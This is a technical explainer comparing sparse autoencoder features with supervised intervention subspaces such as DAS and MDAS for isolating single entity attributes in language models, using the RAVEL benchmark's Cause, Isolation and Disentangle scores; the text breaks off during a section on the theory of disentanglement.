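# Sparse autoencoder features and supervised intervention subspaces: which isolates a single attribute better?

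## The task of changing one fact about an entity and no other

Sparse autoencoders and supervised intervention subspaces are tools for finding where a language model holds a particular piece of information. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal computations, and both work on the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A supervised subspace is learned from examples of how the model's output should change, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a widely used method for learning one.

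When a model processes the word "Paris", the resulting list of numbers encodes the city's country, continent, language and time zone together. If a method has isolated one attribute, such as the country, it should be able to change that attribute without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this requirement into a benchmark, so SAEs and supervised subspaces can be compared on identical tests.

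### The vector at an entity's last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step at layer $\ell$ for token $i$ as

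$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ is the output of the MLP sublayer, a small network that works on one token at a time. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its results to it, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In Llama2-7B, the 32-layer model that Huang and colleagues studied, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each token. The values at one token and one layer make up an activation vector.

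When an entity's name spans several tokens, the last token is the natural place to look for its attributes. Each position in these models takes in information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token of the name has access to the whole name. Geva and colleagues measured what accumulates there in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. At each layer, they projected the token's vector onto the model's vocabulary and calculated what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appear, excluding common words, in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Sukarno", the top tokens in GPT-2 included Indonesia, Buddhist, Palace and Jakarta. In the input embeddings, even the best single token of a name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Most of the increase came from the early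 MLP sublayers.

Later layers then pick out the attribute needed to complete the prompt. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position of the prompt from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. The vector at a token cannot depend on later words, so if a prompt opens with "Paris", the same vector has to serve whether the question is about the country, the language or anything else.

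### Why single neurons mix concepts

Individual coordinates of this vector, or neurons, tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single attribute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

One explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction in the vector space, nearly perpendicular to the others. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a property that is present also registers weakly as several others. This interference is tolerable when properties are sparse, because most properties that could interfere with each other rarely occur together.

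Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also become polysemantic whenever orthogonal feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. We should expect such misalignment in the residual stream because nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another. As Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

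To find where a model represents the country of Paris, we have to look beyond single coordinates of the activation vector. A featurizer, such as a rotation or the encoder of an SAE, maps this vector to a new set of coordinates. A feature is whichever of the new coordinates a method selects as the candidate carrier of the attribute.

### The interchange intervention

To test a proposed feature, researchers transplant its value from one run of the model into another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this operation, the interchange intervention, in terms of a base input, whose run the experimenter alters, and a source input, which supplies the replacement values. Many papers know it as activation patching. With "Paris is in the continent of" as the base prompt and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source prompt, it goes as follows:

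1. Run the model on the source prompt. Take the activation vector at the last token of "Tokyo" at a chosen layer, apply the featurizer, and record the feature's value.
2. Run the model on the base prompt as far as the same layer. Apply the featurizer to the vector at the last token of "Paris", overwrite the feature with the recorded value, leave all other coordinates as they are, and map the result back to an ordinary activation vector.
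3. Let the remaining layers run on the altered vector and read off the next token.

If the output changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature carries the continent, at least for this pair. The experimenter then repeats the swap with a different base prompt, "People in Paris speak". The swap has not affected the language if the output is still "French", but has changed it along with the continent if the output is "Japanese".

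In symbols, with $M$ for the model, $F$ for the feature, $x$ for the base prompt and $x'$ for the source prompt, Huang and colleagues write

$$\mathrm{II}(M, F, x, x') = \tau\big(M_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{GetFeature}(M(x'),\,F)}(x)\big)$$

where $\tau$ picks out the token that the model predicts and the arrow stands for the overwriting in step 2.

Suppose a model has two neurons and encodes continent in the sum of their activations and language in the difference. Paris is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and Tokyo is (2, 6), with a sum of 8 and a difference of −4. Transplanting only Tokyo's continent into Paris means setting the sum to 8 and keeping the difference at 2, which gives (5, 3). Copying only the first neuron from Tokyo gives (2, 1), whose sum of 3 and difference of 1 match neither city's. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the sum and difference directions are orthogonal,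 so a change of coordinates separates the two attributes completely. When properties outnumber dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and a change along one also shifts the value that later layers receive along another.

Huang and colleagues take the feature's new value from a source prompt instead of pushing the feature up or down. They argue that most conceivable interventions set the model's internals to values that no input ever produces, and that the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the model normally works. Using a source prompt ensures that the feature's new value is one that some input produces, but it doesn't ensure this for the whole vector, which after the swap combines parts of the Paris and Tokyo representations.

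### The RAVEL dataset

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) provides entities, attributes and prompts for running this test at scale. It covers five types of entity, and each entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 150 |
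| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 100 |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 60 |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture | 60 |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Each entity has two kinds of prompt. Attribute prompts name the entity and elicit one attribute, in plain sentences or a JSON-like format, sometimes preceded by worked examples. Entity prompts come from Wikipedia and mention the entity without querying any attribute, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Base prompts are always attribute prompts, so that there is an answer to observe, but source prompts can be either kind. Using entity prompts as sources shows whether the feature's value is present even when it isn't needed to continue the text.

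Each test item is a counterfactual pair, which consists of a base prompt, a source prompt, and a label giving the output that the model should produce after the swap. The label is the source entity's value if the base prompt queries the attribute that the feature is meant to carry, and the base entity's own value if it queries any other attribute.

Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways, each time with half for training and a quarter each for development and testing. The Entity split tests the method on cities that were not in the training data, using the same templates, while the Context split uses the same cities with new templates. The Entity split is a stricter test of a claim about "the country" in general, since a method could pass the Context split by learning something specific to each training city.

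They also filter the data for each model, because a swap that fails to produce "Japan" is uninformative if the model could not have placed Tokyo in Japan anyway. For Llama2-7B, they kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate, which left 800 cities and 90 templates with an average accuracy of 97.1%. A latitude or longitude answer counts as correct if it is within two degrees. From this set they drew about 15,000 city pairs for testing on the Entity split and 33,000 on the Context split. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark where the source prompt is called the "counterfactual" input, filters similarly, dropping every example in which the model gets the base or the counterfactual prompt wrong. Because of this filtering, the results cover only facts the model handles well.

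### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Three scores summarise the outcomes. Write $A$ for the target attribute, $F_A$ for the proposed feature, $E$ and $E'$ for the base and source entities, and $A_E$ for the value of $A$ for entity $E$. The Cause score is the share of interventions that turn the target attribute into the source's value:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(M, F_A, x, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

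The Isolation score uses base prompts $x^*$ that query some other attribute $A^*$. It is the share of interventions that leave the answer as it was, computed for each of the other attributes and then averaged over them:

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(M, F_A, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes for that type of entity. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two:

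$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big]$$

For example, suppose a method proposes a feature for a city's country, and the only other attributes are continent and language. The experimenter runs ten interventions on prompts for each attribute. On the country prompts, nine of the ten outputs change to the source city's country, so Cause is 0.9. Four of the ten outputs stay the same on the continent prompts and six of ten on the language prompts, so Isolation is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation, (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. A feature that changed the country in only four of ten cases but never changed the continent or language would have a Cause of 0.4 and an Isolation of 1.0, which also gives a Disentangle score of 0.7.

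The baseline for any method is to swap the entire vector. This replaces all 4,096 numbers at "Paris" with those at "Tokyo", including whatever the model has gathered about the city at that point. If the swap works perfectly, the country always becomes Japan, but the continent also becomes Asia and the language Japanese. Cause is then 1, Isolation is 0 and Disentangle is 0.5, even though the swap hasn't located the country attribute. A method that proposes a smaller feature has to improve on this baseline to justify selecting that feature. In practice, the whole-vector swap scored 40.5% on the Entity split and 39.5% on the Context split for Llama2-7B, averaged over the five entity types. One likely reason these scores fall below 50% is that a model can spread an attribute over several tokens or layers, so a swap at a single site transfers only part of it.

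At the opposite extreme, an empty feature, which swaps nothing, has a Cause of about 0 and an Isolation close to 1, so its Disentangle score is also near 0.5. A method that has found nothing can therefore score about one half, so it helps to look at Cause and Isolation separately.

### What a probe cannot settle

An older method, which takes less compute, is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activation vectors. Because attributes are correlated, a linear probe can predict a city's country accurately even if its weights don't show where the model stores the country. Huang and colleagues chose the city attributes with this in mind. The country entails the continent, and the time zone is a good but imperfect predictor of the country, so a probe trained to predict the country can score well by relying partly on the time zone.

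A probe for country can also pick up the time zone, even when the country is fully readable without it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this kind of mixing can occur even when the vector splits cleanly into one block of coordinates for the concept and another for everything else, and the concept's block suffices for 100% accuracy. Their probe is a linear classifier that maximises its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the other block lines up with the label among those examples, giving it a little weight pushes them further from the boundary. The classifier with the largest margin therefore uses both blocks. Accuracy cannot reveal this, because it is perfect either way. Kumar and colleagues then removed the directions that such probes had found on natural language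 inference, sentiment, tweet and synthetic data. The more strongly the unrelated information correlated with the label, the more of it was removed too.

Probes can also detect information that a model does not use. In a synthetic task, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found probe accuracy well above chance for a property that was pure noise with respect to the model's task. Shi and colleagues therefore put a successful probe near the bottom of their six-level scale of evidence about representations, and reserve the upper levels for interventions with a measured effect on behaviour.

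RAVEL's probe results show how much accuracy depends on the split between training and test data. Linear probes at layer 7 of Llama2-7B predicted a city's country with 78% accuracy on unseen cities and 100% on unseen templates. For the past tense of verbs, accuracy was 0% on unseen verbs and 100% on unseen templates. Each verb has its own past tense, so the right answer for an unseen verb is a class absent from the probe's training data. The perfect score on unseen templates shows that the verb's identity can be read from the vector, but it is not evidence of a general "past tense" direction.

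Every vector in a probe's training set comes from a real city, and in real cities country and time zone are correlated. Counterfactual pairs avoid this correlation by using combinations of attributes that no real city has. After the country is swapped from Tokyo into Paris, the correct answers are "Japan" on the country prompt and Paris's own time zone on the time-zone prompt. A feature that mixes country and time zone will pass on the country prompts but fail on the time-zone prompts, which lowers its Isolation score. The prompts about other attributes matter because a subspace that Huang and colleagues trained only to change the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar gap with concepts such as sentiment and tense. The features they examined were typically sensitive to only one concept,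 yet steering with a feature often affected many.

Some of these demands may be impossible to meet. If a model infers the continent from the country, no feature, however good, will make it output both "Japan" and "Europe" for the same altered vector. Most time-zone labels also begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so changing only the continent can also change the time-zone answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no feature with both Cause and Isolation equal to 1. A low score could therefore reflect the model as much as the method, and the scores are most informative when several methods are tested on the same model and the same pairs.

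## How sparse autoencoder features and supervised subspaces are found

To be evaluated on RAVEL, a method needs a featurizer that maps an activation vector to new coordinates, an inverse that maps them back, and a list of the coordinates that carry the attribute. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) asked entrants to upload these three items for each attribute. An SAE's featurizer is trained on unlabelled text, and the researcher then has to work out which of its thousands of coordinates concern a given attribute, such as country. DAS trains its coordinates for that attribute from the start, so the researcher already knows which ones to list.

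### Training a sparse autoencoder

Write $h$ for an activation vector of $d$ numbers. An SAE has $m$ latents, usually several times more than $d$, and consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$) and a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$). If $h$ points far enough along the encoder direction, the latent becomes active and adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat h$. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a set of unlabelled linear probes. A direction that detects something well may also reflect other signals, so the paper treats the decoder directions as the learned features.

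The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every vector exactly by copying each neuron into two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 latents would then be active on every token, and the penalty discourages this by adding their values to the loss. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of active latents per token, low, but a count has no useful gradient, so they use the L1 penalty instead. Training also holds the decoder directions at a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, without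 becoming any sparser.

This loss favours short, accurate descriptions of activation vectors and has no term for countries or the language model's output. Such descriptions need not be useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could give each vector its own latent, which would reconstruct everything perfectly but offer no insight.

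The choice of training text can still give an SAE an advantage on a particular task. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, and every sentence mentioned an entity from RAVEL's training set. Most later SAEs are general-purpose. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640. *MIB* used two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

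Several variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity:

- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes values above the threshold unchanged, and penalises L0 instead of L1.
- A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the vector on their own, then a larger initial group, and so on.

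The Matryoshka design addresses a problem that can affect attributes such as country and continent. Every city in India is in Asia, so an SAE with an "India" latent and an "Asia" latent would activate both on Mumbai. It can use one fewer active latent by adding the Asia direction to the "India" latent's decoder direction and leaving the "Asia" latent off for Indian cities. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses the existing term "feature absorption" for this and reports an example from a small transformer trained on children's stories, where a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger SAE had a latent for that name alone. If absorption happens to continents, a complete continent feature has to include many country latents, and swapping those will change the country too. The small inner dictionary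 of a Matryoshka SAE has too few latents for one per country, which favors a general "Asia" latent that also covers India.

### Choosing the latents for an attribute

The latents in a trained SAE are unlabeled, so choosing which of the 16,384 candidates represent "country" is a separate step. Researchers have used several methods for it.

Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute's value from the latents. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights pushes most of them to zero, and the feature consists of the latents whose weight exceeds a small threshold. Changing the strength of the penalty changes how many latents the feature includes, and the best strength varied by attribute. Like any probe, this classifier can give a large weight to a latent for a correlated attribute such as the time zone, even if changing that latent would never change the model's answer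 about the country.

Differential binary masking (DBM) avoids this by choosing latents according to what happens when they are swapped. It gives each latent a trainable number $m_i$ and blends the base and source values:

$$z' = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\odot z_{\mathrm{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\odot z_{\mathrm{source}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns $z'$ into an activation vector, and the language model finishes its run. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the counterfactual label, which is low when the model gives that label a high probability. Gradient descent then adjusts $m$.

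Lowering the temperature $T$ turns this soft blend into a nearly yes-or-no choice. At $T = 1$, a latent with $m_i = 0.5$ takes 62% of its value from the source, and one with $m_i = -0.5$ takes 38%. At $T = 0.01$, the shares are almost 100% and 0%. Training therefore starts at a high temperature, where every latent has a useful gradient, and ends at a low one, where the mask is nearly binary. *MIB* lowers $T$ from 1 to 0.01, and Karvonen and colleagues lower it from 1 to 0.0001.

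In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) selected SAE latents with DBM, an approach that both *MIB* and Karvonen and colleagues adopted. DBM also works without an SAE, and Huang and colleagues applied it to residual stream neurons, adding an L1 penalty to keep the mask small.

A third approach is to search written descriptions of latents for ones that match the attribute. A language model writes each description, such as "names of Japanese cities", after reading passages on which the latent is active. Karvonen and colleagues check such descriptions by giving a language model 14 passages, ten random and four chosen because the latent is active on them, and asking it to predict from the description which ones activate the latent. The approach needs no labelled examples of the attribute. However, the description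 covers only the text on which the latent is active, and a latent that is active on Japanese cities may have little effect on what the model under study says about them.

Jørgensen and Hansen match latents to labelled text instead. They use posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent and post, they calculate the share of tokens on which the latent is active, and they predict that the post has a given tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They score these predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the proportion of flagged posts that have the tag) and recall (the proportion of tagged posts that the latent flags). For the tag "baseball", a latent for one baseball team would have high precision but low recall, while a latent for sport in general would have high recall but low precision.

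Plain F1 scores also depend on how common a tag is, so Jørgensen and Hansen rescale the false positives as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, each false positive then counts about ten times. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, remove latents that have a low measured effect on the model's output, and keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs. The output filter adds some causal information, but only about a latent's general influence, not about whether it leaves other attributes unchanged.

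### Reconstruction error in an SAE swap

Once the latents have been chosen, the swap consists of encoding both prompts' vectors, copying the chosen latents from source to base, and decoding the result. Even if nothing has been copied, decoding doesn't return the original vector, because ReLU discards every negative value, the sparsity penalty leaves only a few active latents, and the sum of their decoder directions is an approximation. Huang and colleagues note that an SAE is an invertible featurizer only if its reconstruction error is zero.

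Replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction can do damage before any intervention. Chaudhary and Geiger did this to the vector at the city token in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, using only cities whose country and continent the model knew. On the prompts for their country test, the model retained 95% of this knowledge with the best of four public SAEs and 1% with the worst. A low Isolation score in such a setting may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than the choice of latents.

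The usual remedy is to save what the SAE missed in the base vector, $e = h_{\mathrm{base}} - \hat h_{\mathrm{base}}$, and add it back after decoding:

$$h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z' + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e = h_{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_{i \in F}\big(z_i^{\mathrm{source}} - z_i^{\mathrm{base}}\big)\,d_i$$

where $F$ is the set of chosen latents. The right-hand side follows because the base reconstruction cancels out. The intervention now adds a multiple of each chosen decoder direction to the original vector and does nothing else. If $F$ is empty, the model runs on $h_{\mathrm{base}}$ exactly as it would have without an SAE.

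Adding the error back can lower the Cause score, because anything in $e$ always stays with the base entity. Even if the experimenter replaces every Paris latent with Tokyo's, the result is Tokyo's reconstruction plus Paris's error. If the SAE failed to reconstruct part of the information about the country, that part still indicates France.

Benchmarks handle this trade-off differently. *MIB* adds the base error back in every SAE intervention to make the featurizer invertible. Karvonen and colleagues do the same in some of their other tests, but they left the error term out on RAVEL because it lowered the Cause score and often reduced the Disentangle score by about 0.02. Huang and colleagues use the decoder alone as the inverse. A difference of 0.02 is small, but it is one reason not to compare SAE scores directly across these benchmarks.

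### Learning a subspace with DAS

DAS needs no dictionary. It learns $k$ directions in the activation space, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $R$. The swap is

$$h' = h_{\mathrm{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\mathrm{source}} - h_{\mathrm{base}})$$

$R$ measures how far the source differs from the base along each of the $k$ directions, and $R^{\top}$ converts these differences back into a change to the activation vector. In the two-neuron example where Paris is (3, 1) and Tokyo is (2, 6), the sum of the neurons encodes the continent, so $R$ is the single row $(1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2)$. Tokyo minus Paris is (−1, 5). Applying $R$ gives $4/\sqrt2$, and applying $R^{\top}$ to that gives (2, 2). Adding (2, 2) to Paris gives (5, 3), as before.

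This is the same as rotating the whole vector so that the $k$ directions become the first $k$ coordinates, copying those coordinates from the source, and rotating back. A rotation $Q$ satisfies $Q^{\top}Q = I$, so rotating back recovers the original vector exactly, apart from rounding. DAS therefore has no reconstruction error. Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors. It is also a rotation and needs no labels, so a method can be unsupervised without losing information. Researchers still have to choose among its components, as they do among SAE latents.

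If the reconstruction error is added back, an SAE swap, like a DAS swap, adds multiples of certain directions to the base vector. DAS uses the same directions to read and write values, and it leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. An SAE reads with encoder directions and writes with decoder directions, which overlap with one another, so encoding the altered vector again can change the values of latents that the experimenter left alone.

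Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start with $k$ random perpendicular directions.
2. Take a counterfactual pair, run the model on both prompts, perform the swap at the chosen layer and token, and let the remaining layers finish the base run.
3. Calculate the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(M, F_A, x, x'),\, A_{E'}\big)$, the cross-entropy between the model's output and the source entity's value of the attribute.
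4. Pass the gradient back through the later layers to $R$, adjust $R$ while keeping its rows perpendicular, and repeat with new pairs. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to replace trial-and-error searches through groups of neurons. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that a network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search gave the output this hypothesis predicts in 60% of cases. DAS reached 100% in its best setting, and swapping the groups of neurons closest to the DAS solution gave 73%. These figures come from the training pairs, so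 they show that DAS can find an arrangement that a search over neurons misses, but not how well that arrangement generalises.

The researcher has to choose the number of directions. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 and kept the one with the highest Disentangle score on the development data, which for most attributes was 512 or 2,048. *MIB* uses an eighth of the residual stream for RAVEL, or 512 directions in a stream of 4,096. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which replaces this manual search with a learned mask over the rotated coordinates.

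Other work generalises the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS as a learned invertible function that splits the activation vector into one subspace for each variable and another for everything irrelevant to the task. The function can be nonlinear, and entrants in the BlackboxNLP competition tried versions of DAS that contained small neural networks.

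### The isolation loss in MDAS

The DAS loss measures only whether the target attribute changes. Suppose the later layers of the two-neuron model output "Asia" whenever the sum is above 6 and "Japanese" whenever the difference is below −1. Copying just the second neuron from Tokyo turns Paris into (3, 6), with a sum of 9 and a difference of −3. This changes the continent to Asia, but it also changes the language to Japanese. The correct swap, (5, 3), also produces "Asia" but leaves the language French. The loss does not favor the correct swap, because it does not measure whether the language changes.

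Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues proposed along with RAVEL, adds these questions. For a base prompt $x^*$ about another attribute $A^*$, the correct output after the swap is the base entity's own value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(M, F_A, x^*, x'),\, A^*_E\big)$$

The full loss adds the average over the set $O$ of other attributes to the original loss:

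$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDAS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}} + \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{A^* \in O}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*)$$

These terms are trainable versions of the Cause and Isolation scores, so MDAS optimizes almost exactly what RAVEL measures. The test data contain new entities or new templates, but the attributes that the feature must leave alone are the same in training and testing. A good Isolation score is therefore evidence that the feature leaves those attributes alone, but it is weak evidence about facts that RAVEL doesn't test, such as a city's population.

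The same addition turns DBM into multi-task DBM (MDBM). Karvonen and colleagues used MDBM to choose their SAE latents, with 7,000 training examples, half of which tested whether the target attribute changed and half whether the others stayed the same. Papers use these names inconsistently. Chaudhary and Geiger call their methods DAS and DBM, but their training data pair the country and continent prompts so that one answer has to change and the other has to stay the same. Half of the prompts in one of *MIB*'s country datasets also ask about the continent or the language. What these papers call DAS is in effect closer to MDAS.

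### A subspace from attribute labels alone

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) also produces a linear subspace, but it learns from labels such as "Paris: France" and never intervenes on the language model. It sets a classifier $\theta$ against a subspace with perpendicular directions $W$:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{W}\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^{\top}(I - W^{\top}W)\,h,\ A_{E}\big)$$

The expression $(I - W^{\top}W)h$ is the activation vector with the subspace removed. The classifier is trained to predict the country from this vector, while the subspace is adjusted to make that prediction fail. After training, $W$ should contain the directions a linear classifier could use to predict the country.

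Huang and colleagues then replaced $R$ with $W$ in the DAS swap and tested it on the same pairs. RLAP and DAS both use a rotation as the featurizer and were tried with the same four subspace sizes, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the training signal. RLAP is trained to find directions that reveal the attribute. As with any probe, these may differ from the directions that change the answer, which DAS is trained to find.

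### Where supervision enters

Every method here receives labels at some point except an SAE whose latents a researcher picks by their written descriptions.

| Method | Labels for learning the coordinates | Labels for choosing among them |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1-regularised classifier | None | Attribute values |
| SAE with learned mask | None | Counterfactual outputs |
| SAE with written descriptions | None | None, but the researcher judges which descriptions fit |
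| SAE with F1 score | None | Topic tags on texts |
| DBM on neurons | None, as the neurons are used as they are | Counterfactual outputs |
| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | Attribute values | No separate choice |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs for the target attribute | No separate choice |
| MDAS | Counterfactual outputs for the target and the other attributes | No separate choice |

Huang and colleagues list the supervision of their SAE as "None", which is true only of the dictionary. They selected the latents to test using a classifier trained on attribute values. They also tuned every method's settings on the development data, so even the size of the SAE feature depended on counterfactual labels.

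Comparisons between an unsupervised SAE and a supervised subspace test a fixed dictionary, learned without labels, from which features are selected using labels. When an L1-regularised classifier selects the features, the SAE has weaker labels than DAS as well as a fixed dictionary, so either could explain a gap. A multi-task mask gives the SAE the same kind of labels as MDAS, so the comparison tests more directly whether the dictionary contains directions that separate the attributes.

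### How much each method can adjust

The methods also differ in how many numbers they can fit to the labels. Huang and colleagues report that MDAS achieved high scores with a feature of about 4% of the residual stream. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 164 directions, and each direction has 4,096 entries:

$$164 \times 4{,}096 = 671{,}744$$

A mask over an SAE with 16,384 latents has 16,384 trainable numbers, about 41 times fewer than a subspace with 164 directions. The 164 is illustrative. The nearest size that Huang and colleagues trained was 128 directions, which has 524,288 entries, and the largest they tried was 2,048, which has about 8.4 million.

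$R$ has fewer degrees of freedom than entries, because its rows must be perpendicular and have length 1, and because rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't change the swap. A $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space has $k(d-k)$ degrees of freedom, which is 644,848 for 164 directions. Using this count instead of the number of entries barely changes the comparison.

The mask is less flexible than one would expect from its 16,384 parameters, because each is effectively binary by the end of training, and selecting a latent has no effect if it is inactive for both entities. In the most accurate of the SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested on layer 1 of GPT-2 small, 97.7% of latents were inactive. DAS can also learn directions anywhere in the activation space, whereas the mask can only select from directions that the SAE has already learned. More labels won't help the mask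 if no combination of latents separates country from continent.

The SAE itself is much larger than either. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 latents, its encoder and decoder have about 134 million weights. These were all fixed before the mask was trained, without using counterfactual labels, so they don't give the SAE extra freedom to fit the test. The same weights also serve every attribute, while DAS learns a new subspace for each one. The L1-regularised classifier is an intermediate case. For 158 countries, it can have up to 2.6 million weights, but the intervention uses them only to choose which latents to include.

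DAS has more trainable values than a mask over SAE features, so researchers should train and test it differently. Karvonen and colleagues trained a combined MDAS and MDBM as an upper reference point, using ten passes through the data rather than the two they used for SAE masks, because it had more values to learn. *MIB* trains its RAVEL features on about 30,000 examples, far fewer than the two million entries in a set of 512 directions. A subspace with so many trainable values could fit the training pairs without corresponding to anything the model normally uses, so tests on unseen entities and randomly initialised networks matter more for DAS than for a mask over a fixed dictionary.

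## What each training objective guarantees in theory

There is a theoretical argument that an SAE will isolate attributes less well than a supervised subspace, however large its dictionary. It has four steps:

1. Many different sets of coordinates reproduce the same activation vectors, so accurate reconstruction does not show which coordinates correspond to separate attributes.
2. A sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but it reliably favours the right coordinates only if few attributes are present at a time and none implies another.
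3. A city has all its attributes at once, and its country implies its continent, so the penalty favours latents that combine them.
4. Selecting latents cannot separate attributes that the latents combine.

This argument does not apply to MDAS because the MDAS loss depends on the model's answers, and a direction that combines two attributes produces wrong answers. However, the argument establishes only a tendency, and it assumes that the model's attributes can be separated.

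### Reconstruction does not identify the attributes

A representation is disentangled, in the usual informal sense, if changing one underlying factor of the data changes only one of its coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose the data come from two or more independent factors, $z$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that

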